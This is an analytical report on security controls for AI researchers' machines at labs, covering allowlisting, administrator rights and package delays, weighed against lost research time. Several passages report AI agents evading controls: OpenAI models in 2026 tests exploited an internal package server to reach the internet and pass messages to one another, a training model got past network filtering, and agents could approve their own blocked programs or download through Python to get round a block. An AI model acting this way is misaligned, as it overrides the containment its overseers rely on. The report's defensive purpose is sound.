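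Herley's evidence on browser warnings is also relevant to the one-minute block. He could find no case in which a certificate warning (a notice that a browser could not verify a website's identity) had saved a user from harm, and he cited research by Sunshine and colleagues suggesting that repeated false alarms teach people to ignore such warnings. Researchers may likewise learn to ignore a prompt that asks them to confirm a program. They would then lose very little time to it, because they would approve all programs quickly, including malicious ones.

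### When a coding agent hits the block

A coding agent can try many packages and commands in the time a person takes to try one, and any of them may be blocked. A rate of 40 blocks a week could be too low for a researcher who runs several agents at once. But most of those blocks need not take up the researcher's time, because the agent can look for an approved package, file a request or move on to another task. Its idle time also usually costs less than a person's.

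For agents, the lab should therefore count the blocks that reach a human. Suppose a researcher's agents hit 100 blocks a week. If the agents handle 95 themselves and the researcher spends five minutes on each of the other five, the loss is 25 minutes, or about 1% of the week. If 20 blocks reach the researcher and each takes half an hour, the loss is ten hours. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a raw count of an agent's blocks is a poor measure of lost research time.

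An agent may also defeat the control by approving a blocked program itself. This could happen if researchers can approve programs with one click and the agent has the same permissions. The log would then record a quick resolution even though nobody had checked the program.

OpenAI's models went much further during the tests that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had cut the agents off from the internet but let them install software through an internal package server. The agents exploited flaws in that server to send requests to the internet and leave one another messages. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

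Those tests deliberately used fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An everyday coding agent is therefore probably much less likely to attack a control. But a lab that counts agents' blocks as time saved should still check a sample of how the agents got round them.

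### What OpenAI's security failures cost it

Weak security can also stop research, and for longer than any single block by a security control. OpenAI halted parts of its work at least twice in 2026 after its models got past restrictions on internet access. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward.

| Period in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
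|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Frontier-model runs on research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | A limited route for running code returned fairly quickly; OpenAI then reviewed workloads one by one |
| July or August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August onwards | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
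| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Up to 11 days |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests in August, along with other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company still wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. The Hugging Face attack was one reason for the slowdown, and the company's concern about Astra's hacking skill was another.

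The September pause followed a separate failure, in which a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. A Reuters story on KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake. Reuters confirms that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, but it is unclear whether this included the large run on hold since August.

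Together, the two-week and 11-day pauses come to 25 days, or almost 7% of a year. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.65% in the table, because the pauses covered only part of OpenAI's research and some of the staff moved to security and safety work. If a tenth of the company's research (an invented share) had stopped completely for those 25 days, the loss would have been about 0.7% of a year's work, about the same as for the control with four blocks a week.

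OpenAI's expanded monitoring is also a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. This counts as a cost of security controls, along with blocks and help desks. According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the time lost to the pauses may therefore have resulted from running those tests without it.

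The slowdown also complicates the argument that security puts a lab behind its rivals. OpenAI lost time to a competitor at least partly because its security had failed, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web.

However, these were failures to contain AI models, not breaches of researchers' laptops, so a lab can't count avoiding those lost weeks as a benefit of stricter endpoint controls. A theft that began on a laptop could still stop work while the lab replaced credentials and checked its machines. In the worked example, stopping all 500 researchers for a day would cost $2 million, so a two-day stoppage would cost more than a year of the control. The control would have to prevent about four two-day stoppages every five years to pay for itself from those savings alone.

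## Deciding whether researchers keep administrator rights

Researchers need local administrator rights for only a few kinds of task, and a lab can usually grant those rights for minutes at a time instead of permanently. Removing the rights helps protect a laptop's operating system and security software, but it does much less to protect the files and credentials a thief most wants, because malicious code can read those with an ordinary user's permissions.

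### What the rights allow on each system

On Linux, the root account can change almost anything, including the kernel (the core of the operating system). Researchers with administrator rights normally work from an ordinary account and type `sudo` before any command that needs root access. A lab can let them run every command with `sudo` or only a few specific ones. Macs work similarly, except that Apple's System Integrity Protection stops even root from changing core system files unless someone restarts the machine in recovery mode and turns the protection off.

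*Evolving the Windows User Model*, by a member of a Microsoft security team (spoofy, 2025), explains that Windows traditionally gives an administrator two sets of permissions at sign-in, one restricted and one full. Most programs run with the restricted set, and Windows usually shows a prompt before running a program with the full set.

On all three systems an administrator can load drivers, install software for every user and open other accounts' files. An administrator can also disable logging, encryption and security software, according to a list that Simanovich (2018) posted in *Restricting PC Admin Rights*, a discussion among university IT staff. Many security products now resist removal even by an administrator, so these rights are less dangerous on a well-managed laptop than on a neglected one.

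### Which research tasks need them

The answers below assume each system's usual default settings.

| Task | Needs administrator rights? | Alternative to permanent rights |
|---|---|---|
| Installing most Python packages in the user's own folder | No | None needed |
| Sending jobs to a remote cluster | No, the cluster account decides what the user may do | None needed |
| Installing system-wide packages on Linux | Yes | IT staff preinstall the common ones |
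| Installing an Nvidia GPU driver | Yes, because part of it runs in the kernel | IT staff test one version and distribute it |
| Running containers with Docker's standard set-up on Linux | In effect, yes | A "rootless" set-up, after an administrator prepares the machine |
| Reading an Nvidia GPU's performance counters for low-level profiling | Yes | An administrator changes one driver setting |

Taking away researchers' `sudo` access achieves little if they can still control Docker, which runs programs in containers, packages that include everything a program needs to run. Docker's standard service on Linux runs as root, so anyone who can give it commands can start a container that opens the machine's whole disk, then edit any file. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, defines privileged accounts broadly enough to cover this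 access. Its definition, which IT Leaders quotes, can include software developers with limited privileges if they can still bypass controls.

The two GPU tasks arise on machines with an Nvidia GPU, mostly workstations and cluster servers. Apple supplies the graphics driver with macOS, so a researcher with a current MacBook who trains models on a cluster has no GPU driver to install, and the cluster's staff presumably maintain the drivers there. An exception for GPU work therefore often belongs on one workstation, not on the researcher's laptop. People who write low-level GPU code have the strongest case for an exception, since they may change drivers and settings every day.

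### What removal prevents

The Australian Signals Directorate lists restricting administrator rights among its eight essential security measures. Restricting these rights helps keep security software running and, as the agency explains, makes it harder for malicious code to spread to other machines or resist removal.

But a program running as an ordinary user can still open whatever that user can open, which on a researcher's laptop includes the code, the notes and usually the credentials. The tampered PyTorch component of December 2022 did not need administrator rights to read its victims' files. In the four-step theft described at the start, removing administrator rights barely affects the second step (collecting credentials) or the third (using them elsewhere).

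Malicious code in an everyday account can also wait for the user to become an administrator. On Linux or a Mac, it can plant a fake `sudo` command that records the password the next time the user types it. One Windows attack, described in spoofy, needed no password. Event Viewer, a standard Windows tool, looked up the location of another program in system settings that any ordinary program could edit. An attacker wrote the location of a malicious program there and started Event Viewer. Windows let Event Viewer gain full permissions without a prompt, and the malicious program then ran with the same permissions.

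Direct evidence that removing administrator rights reduces infections is weak. In the same university discussion, Kerner (2018), security chief of the Fashion Institute of Technology in New York, reported that staff who still had the rights had many more virus cases than those who did not, but could not find the exact numbers. People who keep the rights may also install more software or take more risks, so the rights may not explain the whole difference.

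Companies that sell tools for managing administrator rights have published more impressive figures, often claiming that removing the rights would mitigate most of the critical flaws in Microsoft's products. Many of Microsoft's security bulletins carried a standard remark that users with fewer rights could be less affected than administrators, and the companies typically counted every flaw with that remark. If 75 of a year's 100 critical flaws had it, a company would report that removing the rights mitigates 75% of them, although an attacker using any of the 75 might still be able to read the user's files. This method also gives a flaw that nobody has exploited the same weight as one that criminals use daily. It leaves out stolen passwords and tampered packages, since neither requires a flaw in Windows.

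### Four arrangements

Labs can choose among four basic arrangements. The signs of failure in the table are inferences from how each one works.

| Arrangement | Case for it | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rights on the everyday account | No waiting, and a researcher can repair a fault at midnight | Machines with security software off or out of date; holders who have not used the rights for months |
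| A separate administrator account | Malicious code in the everyday account does not get the rights automatically | People stay signed in to the administrator account all day, or read e-mail from it |
| Just-in-time elevation | Nearly the same freedom, with a record of each use | Dozens of elevations a day by one person; meaningless reasons; a log that nobody reads |
| No rights | Fewest ways to weaken the machine; suits a fixed set of tools | Long queues; shared administrator passwords; work moving to personal machines |

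The method from the previous section shows why the choice between just-in-time access and no administrator rights depends on how often a researcher needs them. If a researcher needs them ten times a week and each elevation takes 30 seconds, just-in-time access takes five minutes, or 0.2% of a 40-hour week. If the same researcher has no rights and loses 30 minutes on each request to the IT team, that adds up to five hours, or 12.5%. Someone who needs the rights once a month would lose about seven minutes a week without them, and might not notice.

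Governments disagree about how much freedom developers should have. In an early draft of *Secure your development environment*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepted that developers often need root to do their jobs and will find clever ways round obstacles. Its examples of good practice included an IT department that responds to requests so quickly that developers don't need root, and an employer that lets developers control their machines but trains them and monitors what they do. It also advised employers to assume that an attacker has already compromised the development environment, and to put further controls between it and critical systems.

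Microsoft is less willing to rely on developers' judgement. It warns that developers often believe they can spot malware and phishing, but that their environments are too large for anyone to know completely. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells products that restrict access, but the PyTorch attack supports the warning, since someone who installed the tampered package had little reason to suspect it.

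The ASD is stricter. It wants a separate administrator account for each person who needs one, with no internet access except where managing cloud services requires it. It also rejects temporarily giving administrator rights to an ordinary user's account, as some popular just-in-time tools do, probably because malicious code already in the account could use the rights as soon as the user gets them. The internet rule would be awkward for researchers, because an administrator account that can't go online can't download system packages. A lab could get round this by keeping approved copies of them on an internal server.

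Newer just-in-time designs combine temporary rights with a separate account. Microsoft's Administrator protection, a Windows feature, creates a hidden administrator account linked to the user's own. Only certain system processes can sign in to the hidden account. When the user approves a task, Windows runs it from that account and then discards the permissions. The two accounts no longer share settings, so the Event Viewer attack fails. According to spoofy, Microsoft tested 79 known ways round the old prompt, and the new design fully or partly blocked all but one. A user can still approve a legitimate program without noticing that it loads a malicious component. The feature also took time to arrive. Microsoft re-enabled it in a test version of Windows in March 2026, according to *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7961 (Beta Channel)* (2026).

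How long administrator access lasts matters more when researchers use coding agents. After a user enters a password for `sudo`, Linux and macOS typically accept more `sudo` commands from the same terminal for several minutes without asking again. During that time, an agent working in that terminal could run `sudo` commands too. A lab can set this period to zero or run agents in a separate account that can't use `sudo`.

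Another option is to give researchers root inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the real one. The NCSC draft suggests a similar setup, in which the developer opens a less restricted environment from a locked-down laptop. The researcher can then install system packages and run containers but can't change the laptop itself. Any credentials inside the virtual machine are still exposed, so the lab should keep only those required for the work done there.

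### What happened when universities removed the rights

Universities are a useful comparison because many AI researchers trained in them. Bryan Lewis and Eric Rzeszut, IT managers at a University of Virginia business school, surveyed university IT staff in 2017 and 2022 for EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine about technology in higher education. In a 2018 article, they called automatic administrator rights distressingly common. In the 2022 survey, which had 59 respondents, nearly 30% of institutions gave every employee these rights automatically, about the same share as in 2017. Plans to tighten the rules and plans to loosen them had both become more common.

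These figures partly support the idea that labs inherited loose controls from universities. If they are typical, most institutions do not grant administrator rights automatically, and many researchers will have had to ask for them at least once. However, the survey is small, and central IT staff may know little about machines that research groups buy and run themselves.

The IT staff who responded were more worried in 2022 than in 2017 that academics would react badly to losing administrator rights, though their answers don't show how academics actually behaved. At some institutions, the expectation of a bad reaction may be enough to prevent a change. Chiarello (2018), an engineer at Bryn Mawr College, wrote in the mailing-list discussion that all proposals to restrict the rights there "have been squelched before getting very far".

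Other universities went ahead with removing administrator rights. EDUCAUSE's *Controlling the Captains of Your Desktops* (2018) reports that Towson University in Maryland removed permanent rights from nearly all Windows computers used by its academics and other staff. The agricultural college at Virginia Tech, which has about 1,400 full-time employees, tried the change in one department in January 2022. IT staff spent February answering questions at five departments' faculty meetings, and the college removed the rights from every machine on 1 March. By day 31, 63 people, or about 4.5%, had asked for administrator rights, and the IT team was receiving about four tickets a day.

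That is roughly one ticket per employee every 70 working weeks. The invented lab in the costing example had 0.4 help requests per researcher per week, about 28 times as many. AI researchers would surely ask more often than the staff of a county farm-advice office, but the gap suggests a lab should count requests before assuming they will overwhelm its help desk.

The college softened the change with a tool that lets people temporarily give themselves administrator rights. Lewis and Rzeszut's school also uses one, Make Me Admin, on 294 Windows machines. They recommend it, and so does Seymour (2018), who ran a similar arrangement at Sinclair Community College and admits to being biased towards it. Fast help also seems to matter. Gould (2018), an information security officer for research at Arizona State University, supported removing the rights but had just felt "the pain" of trying to install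 work software without them. Gould thought responsive support was crucial to getting people to accept such a policy.

### Google's 2023 pilot

Google met resistance when it piloted stricter controls in July 2023. According to CNBC's *Google restricting internet access to some employees to reduce cyberattack risk*, Google selected more than 2,500 employees to work on desktop computers without general internet access. They would still be able to use internal web tools and Google's own sites, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Some would also lose root access, so they could not run administrative commands or install software. After receiving feedback, Google let people opt out and opened the pilot to volunteers. Employees who needed the internet for their jobs could get exceptions.

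Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security, responded publicly that the company was not turning off the internet. In a fuller version of the post reproduced by ReversingLabs, Adkins described a short test on a small number of "very specific machines" and wrote that testers had full internet access on other devices and could opt out. IT Brew took this to mean that Google did not plan to extend the restrictions to the whole company. Adkins's description is consistent with CNBC's figure of 2,500 employees, which was only about 1.4% of the roughly 180,000 people Google's parent company employed at the time.

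The pilot shows that employees' objections, or the prospect of them, can loosen a control before it takes effect, even at a company with a large security team and a clear reason to act. Google had warned in internal materials that a compromised device could expose user data and infrastructure code. But the objections may have been mainly about the internet restrictions, since only some participants were to lose root access. CNBC does not report how many people opted out or whether any of them were AI researchers.

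The opt-out also limits what Google could learn from the pilot. If the people who expected the most disruption opted out and enthusiasts replaced them, the pilot would underestimate how disruptive the same rules would be for everyone. Some developers may have minded very little. An anonymous commenter on *Google Reportedly Disconnecting Employees from the Internet* (2023), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, appeared to be affected and strongly favoured the policy. The commenter's development machine did not need general internet access, and a separate laptop still had it. Nobody can verify who wrote the comment, but the arrangement matches what Adkins described.

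### Microsoft's locked-down machines

Microsoft has used second machines on a much larger scale. Its *Protecting high-risk environments with secure admin workstations*, an archived account from the Windows 10 era, reports about 35,000 locked-down workstations that ran only approved programs. Staff with one of these workstations either kept an ordinary computer for daily work or used a virtual machine on the workstation for e-mail and documents. If a toolkit needed administrator rights to install, the IT team could preinstall it instead of giving the user those rights.

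Microsoft later deployed over 15,000 more locked-down devices in three months, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). In November 2024 it moved 28,000 high-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops, which run on a server and appear on the user's screen. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* adds that Microsoft was still working to improve the experience of using them.

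By November 2025, Microsoft required a locked-down device for all access to its production systems, which serve customers. It had also reduced permanent administrator access to its source-code systems and required just-in-time elevation there, which grants administrator rights temporarily when they are needed.

These figures come from Microsoft and cover how many machines it restricted, but not how much time its engineers lost. They show that a software company can enforce such rules on tens of thousands of technical staff. But running a production service is more predictable than research, and an engineer who uses the same dozen tools every week will rarely need a new one. The closest equivalent at an AI lab is access to the weights. The lab could require a locked-down machine for that access and restrict the researcher's main laptop less.

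Microsoft calls its approach relatively expensive because each person needs two computers. For an AI lab, the hardware would be a minor cost. At an assumed $3,000 per laptop, replaced every three years, a second machine costs $1,000 a year, which equals the cost of 2.4 minutes a week of a researcher's time if the researcher costs $1 million a year. Switching between the machines could easily take longer than that. Microsoft cautions in *Use privileged access workstations* that people tend to abandon secure set-ups that make them less productive.

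### Choosing for a particular researcher

None of this evidence shows how AI labs set up their researchers' laptops, so a lab has to infer what would work from evidence about other technical staff. The lab should first consider what a researcher's machine can access. If it can access model weights, the researcher should have no administrator rights on it, and the lab should supply a second machine or a virtual desktop for work that requires those rights.

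On other research laptops, just-in-time elevation through a separate account is the best default. The lab can approve most requests automatically at first and use the log to learn who needs what. If 40 people request administrator rights every week to install the same system package, the IT team should preinstall it. If someone has not requested them for three months, permanent rights would add risk without saving time.

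Permanent rights make sense for a few people, such as an engineer who tests GPU drivers daily on a workstation that can't reach the weights. Two organisations outside AI show what conditions a lab might attach. Under its *Requests for Full-Time Administrative Privileges*, Southern Methodist University in Texas considers full-time rights for computers that its IT staff manage. *Using Devices with Privileged Access*, from the UK's environment department (Defra), requires a manager to arrange the extra access for "developer laptops" and bars staff from using their own devices for official work or trying to turn off malware scanning.

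## Deciding what software may be installed and run

Most researchers could probably work on a laptop that runs only approved programs, provided they can approve ordinary ones themselves within seconds. Far fewer could work if they had to ask permission before installing each Python package. People call both rules "software control", but the usual allowlisting tools check programs and ignore most Python packages. Allowlisting therefore disrupts researchers' work less than they may fear, but the lab also gets less protection than its security team may hope for.

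### Why research needs new packages every day

A package is a bundle of code for other programs to use. Machine-learning researchers mostly write in Python and build on one another's published code, and each published project has its own list of packages, often in particular versions. To try a method from last week's paper, a researcher downloads its code, creates a fresh environment (a folder with its own set of packages) and installs everything on the list. The next project may need a different version of the same package, so the researcher creates another environment. (This is an account of common practice, not a measurement.)

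Many packages are installed automatically because other software depends on them. One example is LiteLLM, which gives programs a single way to call AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that some engineers never install LiteLLM themselves but have it because they use frameworks that depend on it, such as DSPy and CrewAI.

Suppose an environment contains 200 packages and each gets a new version once a month. That makes 2,400 new versions a year, or about ten per working day. At 30 minutes per review, one environment would take five hours of a reviewer's day. Researchers could share reviews, since many use the same packages, but people working on the newest methods also need packages that nobody at the lab has seen. A ban on unreviewed packages would stop them from running much newly published code.

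### How an allowlist recognises a program

Allowlisting applies to programs that the operating system can start directly. Google wrote Santa, a free, well-documented allowlisting tool for Macs, and North Pole Security now maintains it. Whenever something tries to start a program, Santa looks for a rule that matches the program's file. The table lists the main kinds of rule in North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, and the last column is partly inference.

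| The rule identifies a program by | After the program's next update | What else the rule lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents | The rule no longer matches | Nothing |
| Its signing ID, the name under which a developer signs one program | The rule usually still matches | Anything the developer signs under that name |
| Its developer | The rule still matches | Everything the developer signs |
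| Its folder | The rule still matches | Any program that anyone puts in the folder |
| The compiler that produced it | Santa writes a new rule for the new version | Anything the compiler produces on that machine |

Santa checks hashes first, then signing IDs, then developers, and applies the first rule that matches. A lab can therefore trust a developer in general and still block one of its products.

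A signature shows only whose certificate was used to sign a file. Someone who steals a developer's signing certificate can sign malware with it, and the malware will pass any rule that trusts that developer. Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has been revoked. macOS has its own protections, but the lab's security team should also delete the rule that trusts the developer if the certificate is stolen.

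A lab can introduce allowlisting in five steps:

1. Run the tool in monitor mode. In this mode Santa records every program that starts and stops only those on a blocklist.
2. Write rules for the programs that appear most often in the log.
3. Approve the compilers that staff use. Santa then watches the files an approved compiler writes and creates a rule for each new program, valid for six months and only on that machine.
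4. Switch to lockdown mode, in which only programs that match a rule can run, starting with the people whose machines run the fewest unknown programs.
5. Let users resolve most blocks themselves. A server checks the blocked file for malware and, if it finds none, offers the user a button that approves the program on their own laptop.

The third step, compiler approval, matters most to people who write programs in languages such as C++ or Go, because every build produces a file with a new hash. Without it, the laptop would block their program each time they tested a change. But an attacker who gets source code onto the laptop and compiles it there also gets an approved program.

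### Why an approved Python can run anything

A Python program is a text file, called a script, that the Python interpreter reads and carries out. The operating system starts the interpreter, so the allowlist checks only the interpreter. Once a lab has approved the interpreter, any script can run, including one from a stranger's package.

North Pole Security's *Known limitations* says that Santa ignores scripts because its developers judged that managing them would be more trouble for administrators than it was worth. Santa also doesn't check the libraries that a program loads while running, which include the compiled parts of packages like PyTorch.

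A stricter tool could check every script's hash, but the hash changes each time a researcher edits the script. Approving every script in certain folders would avoid that problem, but malicious code running under the researcher's account could write its own scripts there.

An allowlist like Santa's doesn't block most installations of Python packages, which weakens the common argument that researchers need an exemption to try new packages. It mainly blocks unfamiliar command-line tools, locally compiled programs and some versions of Python itself. Because most packages install without being blocked, a security team also can't present the allowlist as protection against tampered ones.

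### Figma's rollout

Figma put all its company laptops into lockdown in about three months. Aaron Osborne described the project in a company blog post, according to issue *#287* of the newsletter tl;dr sec. The details and figures below come from a third-party summary of that post, sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026).

Figma started with a control that users would hardly notice. Santa can limit which programs open a particular file, and Figma used this to let only the browser read its cookies, which keep people signed in to websites. The restriction also applies to scripts, so it covers part of the Python gap. Figma had the restriction on every laptop months before any laptop entered lockdown.

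In their slides *Santa Past, Present, And Future*, Markowsky and White, who both led work on Santa at Google, recommend similar rules for files that contain access tokens. Such rules would be harder to apply on a researcher's machine. If the researcher's own scripts must read a cloud credential, a rule that lets Python open the file will also let a malicious Python script open it.

Figma then ran Santa in monitor mode, wrote rules for the most common programs and moved people into lockdown in stages.

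| Share of laptops in lockdown | Who joined, and what else happened |
|---|---|
| 10% | People with no unknown programs in the past month |
| 25%, 50% and 70% | People with fewer than ten different unknown programs; at 70%, all new staff started in lockdown |
| 98% | Most of the engineers and data scientists who made up the last 30%; Figma then paused for a month to investigate the machines with the most trouble |
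| 100% | Everyone; a laptop outside lockdown could no longer reach internal systems |

Until the last stage, anyone at Figma could type a command in Slack to put their laptop back into monitor mode while the security team investigated. This limited the harm from a bad rule, and the team could tell from frequent use of the command where the rules were causing trouble. Figma removed the command once everyone was in lockdown, because it would otherwise have become a permanent exemption open to all.

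About 150 general rules, based on signing IDs and developers, covered most programs. Figma preferred signing IDs because trusting a whole developer can allow too much. For example, allowing everything from LogMeIn would include its remote-access tool, which an intruder could use to control the laptop. About 50 other rules blocked unwanted programs, including remote-access tools. Figma also had about ten rules approving compilers and about 50 approving narrowly defined folders.

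Tools from public sources such as Homebrew, a popular installer for Macs, needed a different method because their hashes change with every update. Figma listed about 200 of these packages, and an automated job looked up their current hashes every 30 minutes. This produced about 80,000 rules, which took a new laptop several minutes to download. If the connection dropped during that time, Santa could block Chrome, Slack or Zoom on someone's first day. Figma fixed this by storing rules for essential programs on the laptop itself.

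When Santa blocked a program, a Slack app notified the user, ran malware checks and offered to approve it. At first an approval could take up to 60 seconds to reach the laptop, and people who retried the program before then were blocked again. Figma cut the delay to about three seconds. If a newly approved program later asked for access to the whole disk, a separate system withdrew that permission until the security team had reviewed it.

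After the rollout, about 95% of Figma's staff had no more than three to four blocks a week. Users resolved over 90% of blocks themselves, and the median user had three personal rules. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, almost everyone would have lost no more than 0.65% of the working week. But the minutes per block in that example were invented, and sysdesign-wiki doesn't report how long it took to resolve the blocks that users didn't resolve themselves.

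The company-wide percentile doesn't separate out technical staff, but the rollout stages limit how many of them could have been blocked far more often than everyone else. Engineers and data scientists had the last 30% of laptops in the rollout. Even if all of the most-blocked 5% of staff were in this group, they would make up one in six of it, and the rest would have had four blocks a week or fewer. They had few blocks partly because Figma had loosened some rules for them.

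### The trouble with Anaconda

Figma's allowlist was hardest to apply to users of Anaconda, a popular bundle of Python and scientific packages. Anaconda signs each copy of Python on the laptop where it is installed. These signatures give every copy a different hash and do not identify a developer. A rule that allows one laptop's copy by its hash therefore doesn't match the copy on another laptop, and a broader rule can't allow all copies by their developer.

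Figma changed its server so that looser rules applied only to the groups that needed them. Approving every program in Anaconda's folders, or everything the signing tool produced, on all its laptops would have been riskier, because malware could have copied itself into one of the folders or run the signing tool on itself.

That compromise works less well at an AI lab, because the people who need looser rules also have the laptops a thief most wants. Suppose 10% of a design company's staff use Anaconda. A looser rule for them leaves the other 90% of machines under strict control, including most of the valuable ones. But if 80% of the staff who can read a lab's research code use Anaconda, the same rule weakens control over most of the lab's valuable machines.

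A better option is for the lab to have everyone install the same unmodified build of Python. Its hash would then be identical on every laptop of the same type, and one rule per version would cover them all. Researchers would have to change how they create environments, and some older projects might need repairs. This approach is an inference from how the rules work, and Figma does not report having tried it. A lab could also keep Anaconda off laptops and run it only on remote machines, where other controls apply.

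Some of what Figma built for itself is now for sale. North Pole Security's *News from the North Pole* reports that the company's product, Workshop, began offering automatic package rules in January 2026, and that macOS 27 has built-in lists of allowed and denied programs. A lab that rejected allowlisting a few years ago because of the set-up work should reconsider it.

### Google's Macs and Anthropic's laptops

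Google used Santa on a far larger scale. Markowsky and White say that most of Google's endpoints ran in lockdown. They also found central lists impossible to maintain at that size, so Google let employees vote to approve software. North Pole Security says that Google ran Santa on more than 100,000 Macs over more than a decade and that developers' work did not suffer. North Pole Security sells allowlisting software, so its claim about developers' work needs more support than it gives. Neither source separates Google's AI researchers from its other staff.

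Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) is the most direct public statement on allowlisting from a leading AI lab. It lists allowlisting on employees' devices among more than 100 new security controls, along with limits on outgoing data. Anthropic wrote that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware", a limited claim that is consistent with the gap Python leaves in allowlisting.

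In the same document, Anthropic said it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so the controls had exceptions. It did not say whether researchers had these exceptions or whether any applied to allowlisting. It also did not publish block rates or how much time staff lost. It said that changes to its code reviews had not significantly slowed engineering, but that statement does not cover laptops.

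RAND's 2024 benchmarks first include strict allowlisting at SL4. Anthropic introduced some form of it to meet a less demanding standard, which does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. Anthropic evidently considered the burden acceptable even for defending against lesser attackers. How strict its version was for researchers is unknown.

### Two package attacks in 2026

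On 24 March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Both contained code that steals credentials. In one version, the code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM. The other version only had to be installed, because the attackers had hidden the code in a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). PyPI quarantined both versions within about three hours.

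In the second attack, in May 2026, a group called TeamPCP abused weaknesses in the publishing process to distribute 84 malicious packages connected with TanStack, a set of open-source tools for web developers, according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*. The malware affected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers reached some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took a limited number of credentials from those repositories.

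OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used these credentials or taken any other code. The affected repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and required everyone with its Mac apps to update. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code. It is not publicly known whether either employee was a researcher, but the attack followed the first steps of the theft described at the start, moving from a package to an employee's device and then to internal code. This account comes from OpenAI itself, unlike most evidence about lab laptops.

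OpenAI was already introducing a minimum release age, a setting that makes the package installer ignore versions published too recently. The setting would have prevented the download, but the two devices had not yet received it. The table compares it with other controls. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, except for OpenAI's statement about its own case.

| Control | LiteLLM, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 |
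|---|---|---|
| Minimum release age | A wait of one day would have been enough | Would have prevented the download, according to OpenAI |
| Checking that a package matches the project's public releases | Would probably have caught it, since the false versions had no matching release on GitHub | Might have missed it, since the attackers hijacked the project's own release process |
| Allowlisting of programs | Would not have stopped code that ran inside an approved Python | Probably little help, since an approved interpreter normally runs such packages too |
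| Letting only the browser read its cookies | Would have protected the cookies but not keys that Python programs normally read | Would have protected the cookies but not credentials in the code repositories |
| Removing administrator rights | Little help, since the user's own permissions were enough to read the user's files | Probably little help, for the same reason |

A minimum release age also takes up little of a researcher's time. If a researcher needs a brand-new version twice a month and spends ten minutes each time getting permission, that comes to under five minutes a week, or about 0.2% of working time. Anyone who tests the nightly builds of a library like PyTorch would lose more time, because they always need versions newer than the limit allows.

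The delay applies to security fixes too, so the lab needs a quick way to let urgent ones through. It also depends on someone else discovering the malware during the wait, and an attacker who expects the delay can write code that does nothing suspicious for the first month.

### How much freedom to give

A lab can lock down most researchers' computers, offer self-service approval, and let researchers freely install packages that have passed a waiting period. The packages should come from an internal server that enforces the wait, because the user or malware may be able to change a setting on the laptop. The server then becomes a target itself, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped through one in July 2026.

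Researchers who need the newest software versions every day can use a remote machine with no waiting period, as long as it stores no credentials for the main code repository or the weights. This arrangement is somewhat less convenient, but it also suits people who run unfamiliar compiled programs all day.

Laptops and workstations with direct access to the weights need stricter rules. Users should not be able to approve programs on their own, and every package should come from a reviewed set. These rules will slow the work, but only for the small number of people whom RAND would allow such access. If a lab finds that hundreds of researchers need direct access, reducing that number will probably improve security more than adding another control to their machines.

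### Software that a coding agent installs

A coding agent that runs with its user's permissions can install anything the user can. When a script fails because a package is missing, the agent may find a package, install it and run it before the researcher knows which one it chose. Each installation carries the same risk as one the researcher makes by hand, and the agent may make many more of them.

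Allowlisting does little to restrain an agent that writes Python, for the reasons already given. Newer versions of the tools can at least apply different rules to programs started by an agent and those started by a person. North Pole Security's Workshop lets a lab tag everything that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) starts and write rules for whatever has the tag. One of the company's examples allows `curl`, the Mac's standard download tool, except when Claude runs it. An agent could get round that rule by downloading the file with Python.

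To keep an agent from approving its own blocked programs, a lab can ask for a fingerprint. Since early 2026, Santa has been able to require one before a program runs. Asking for a fingerprint at every approval would slow researchers down a little, and asking only when an agent triggered the block would slow them down less.

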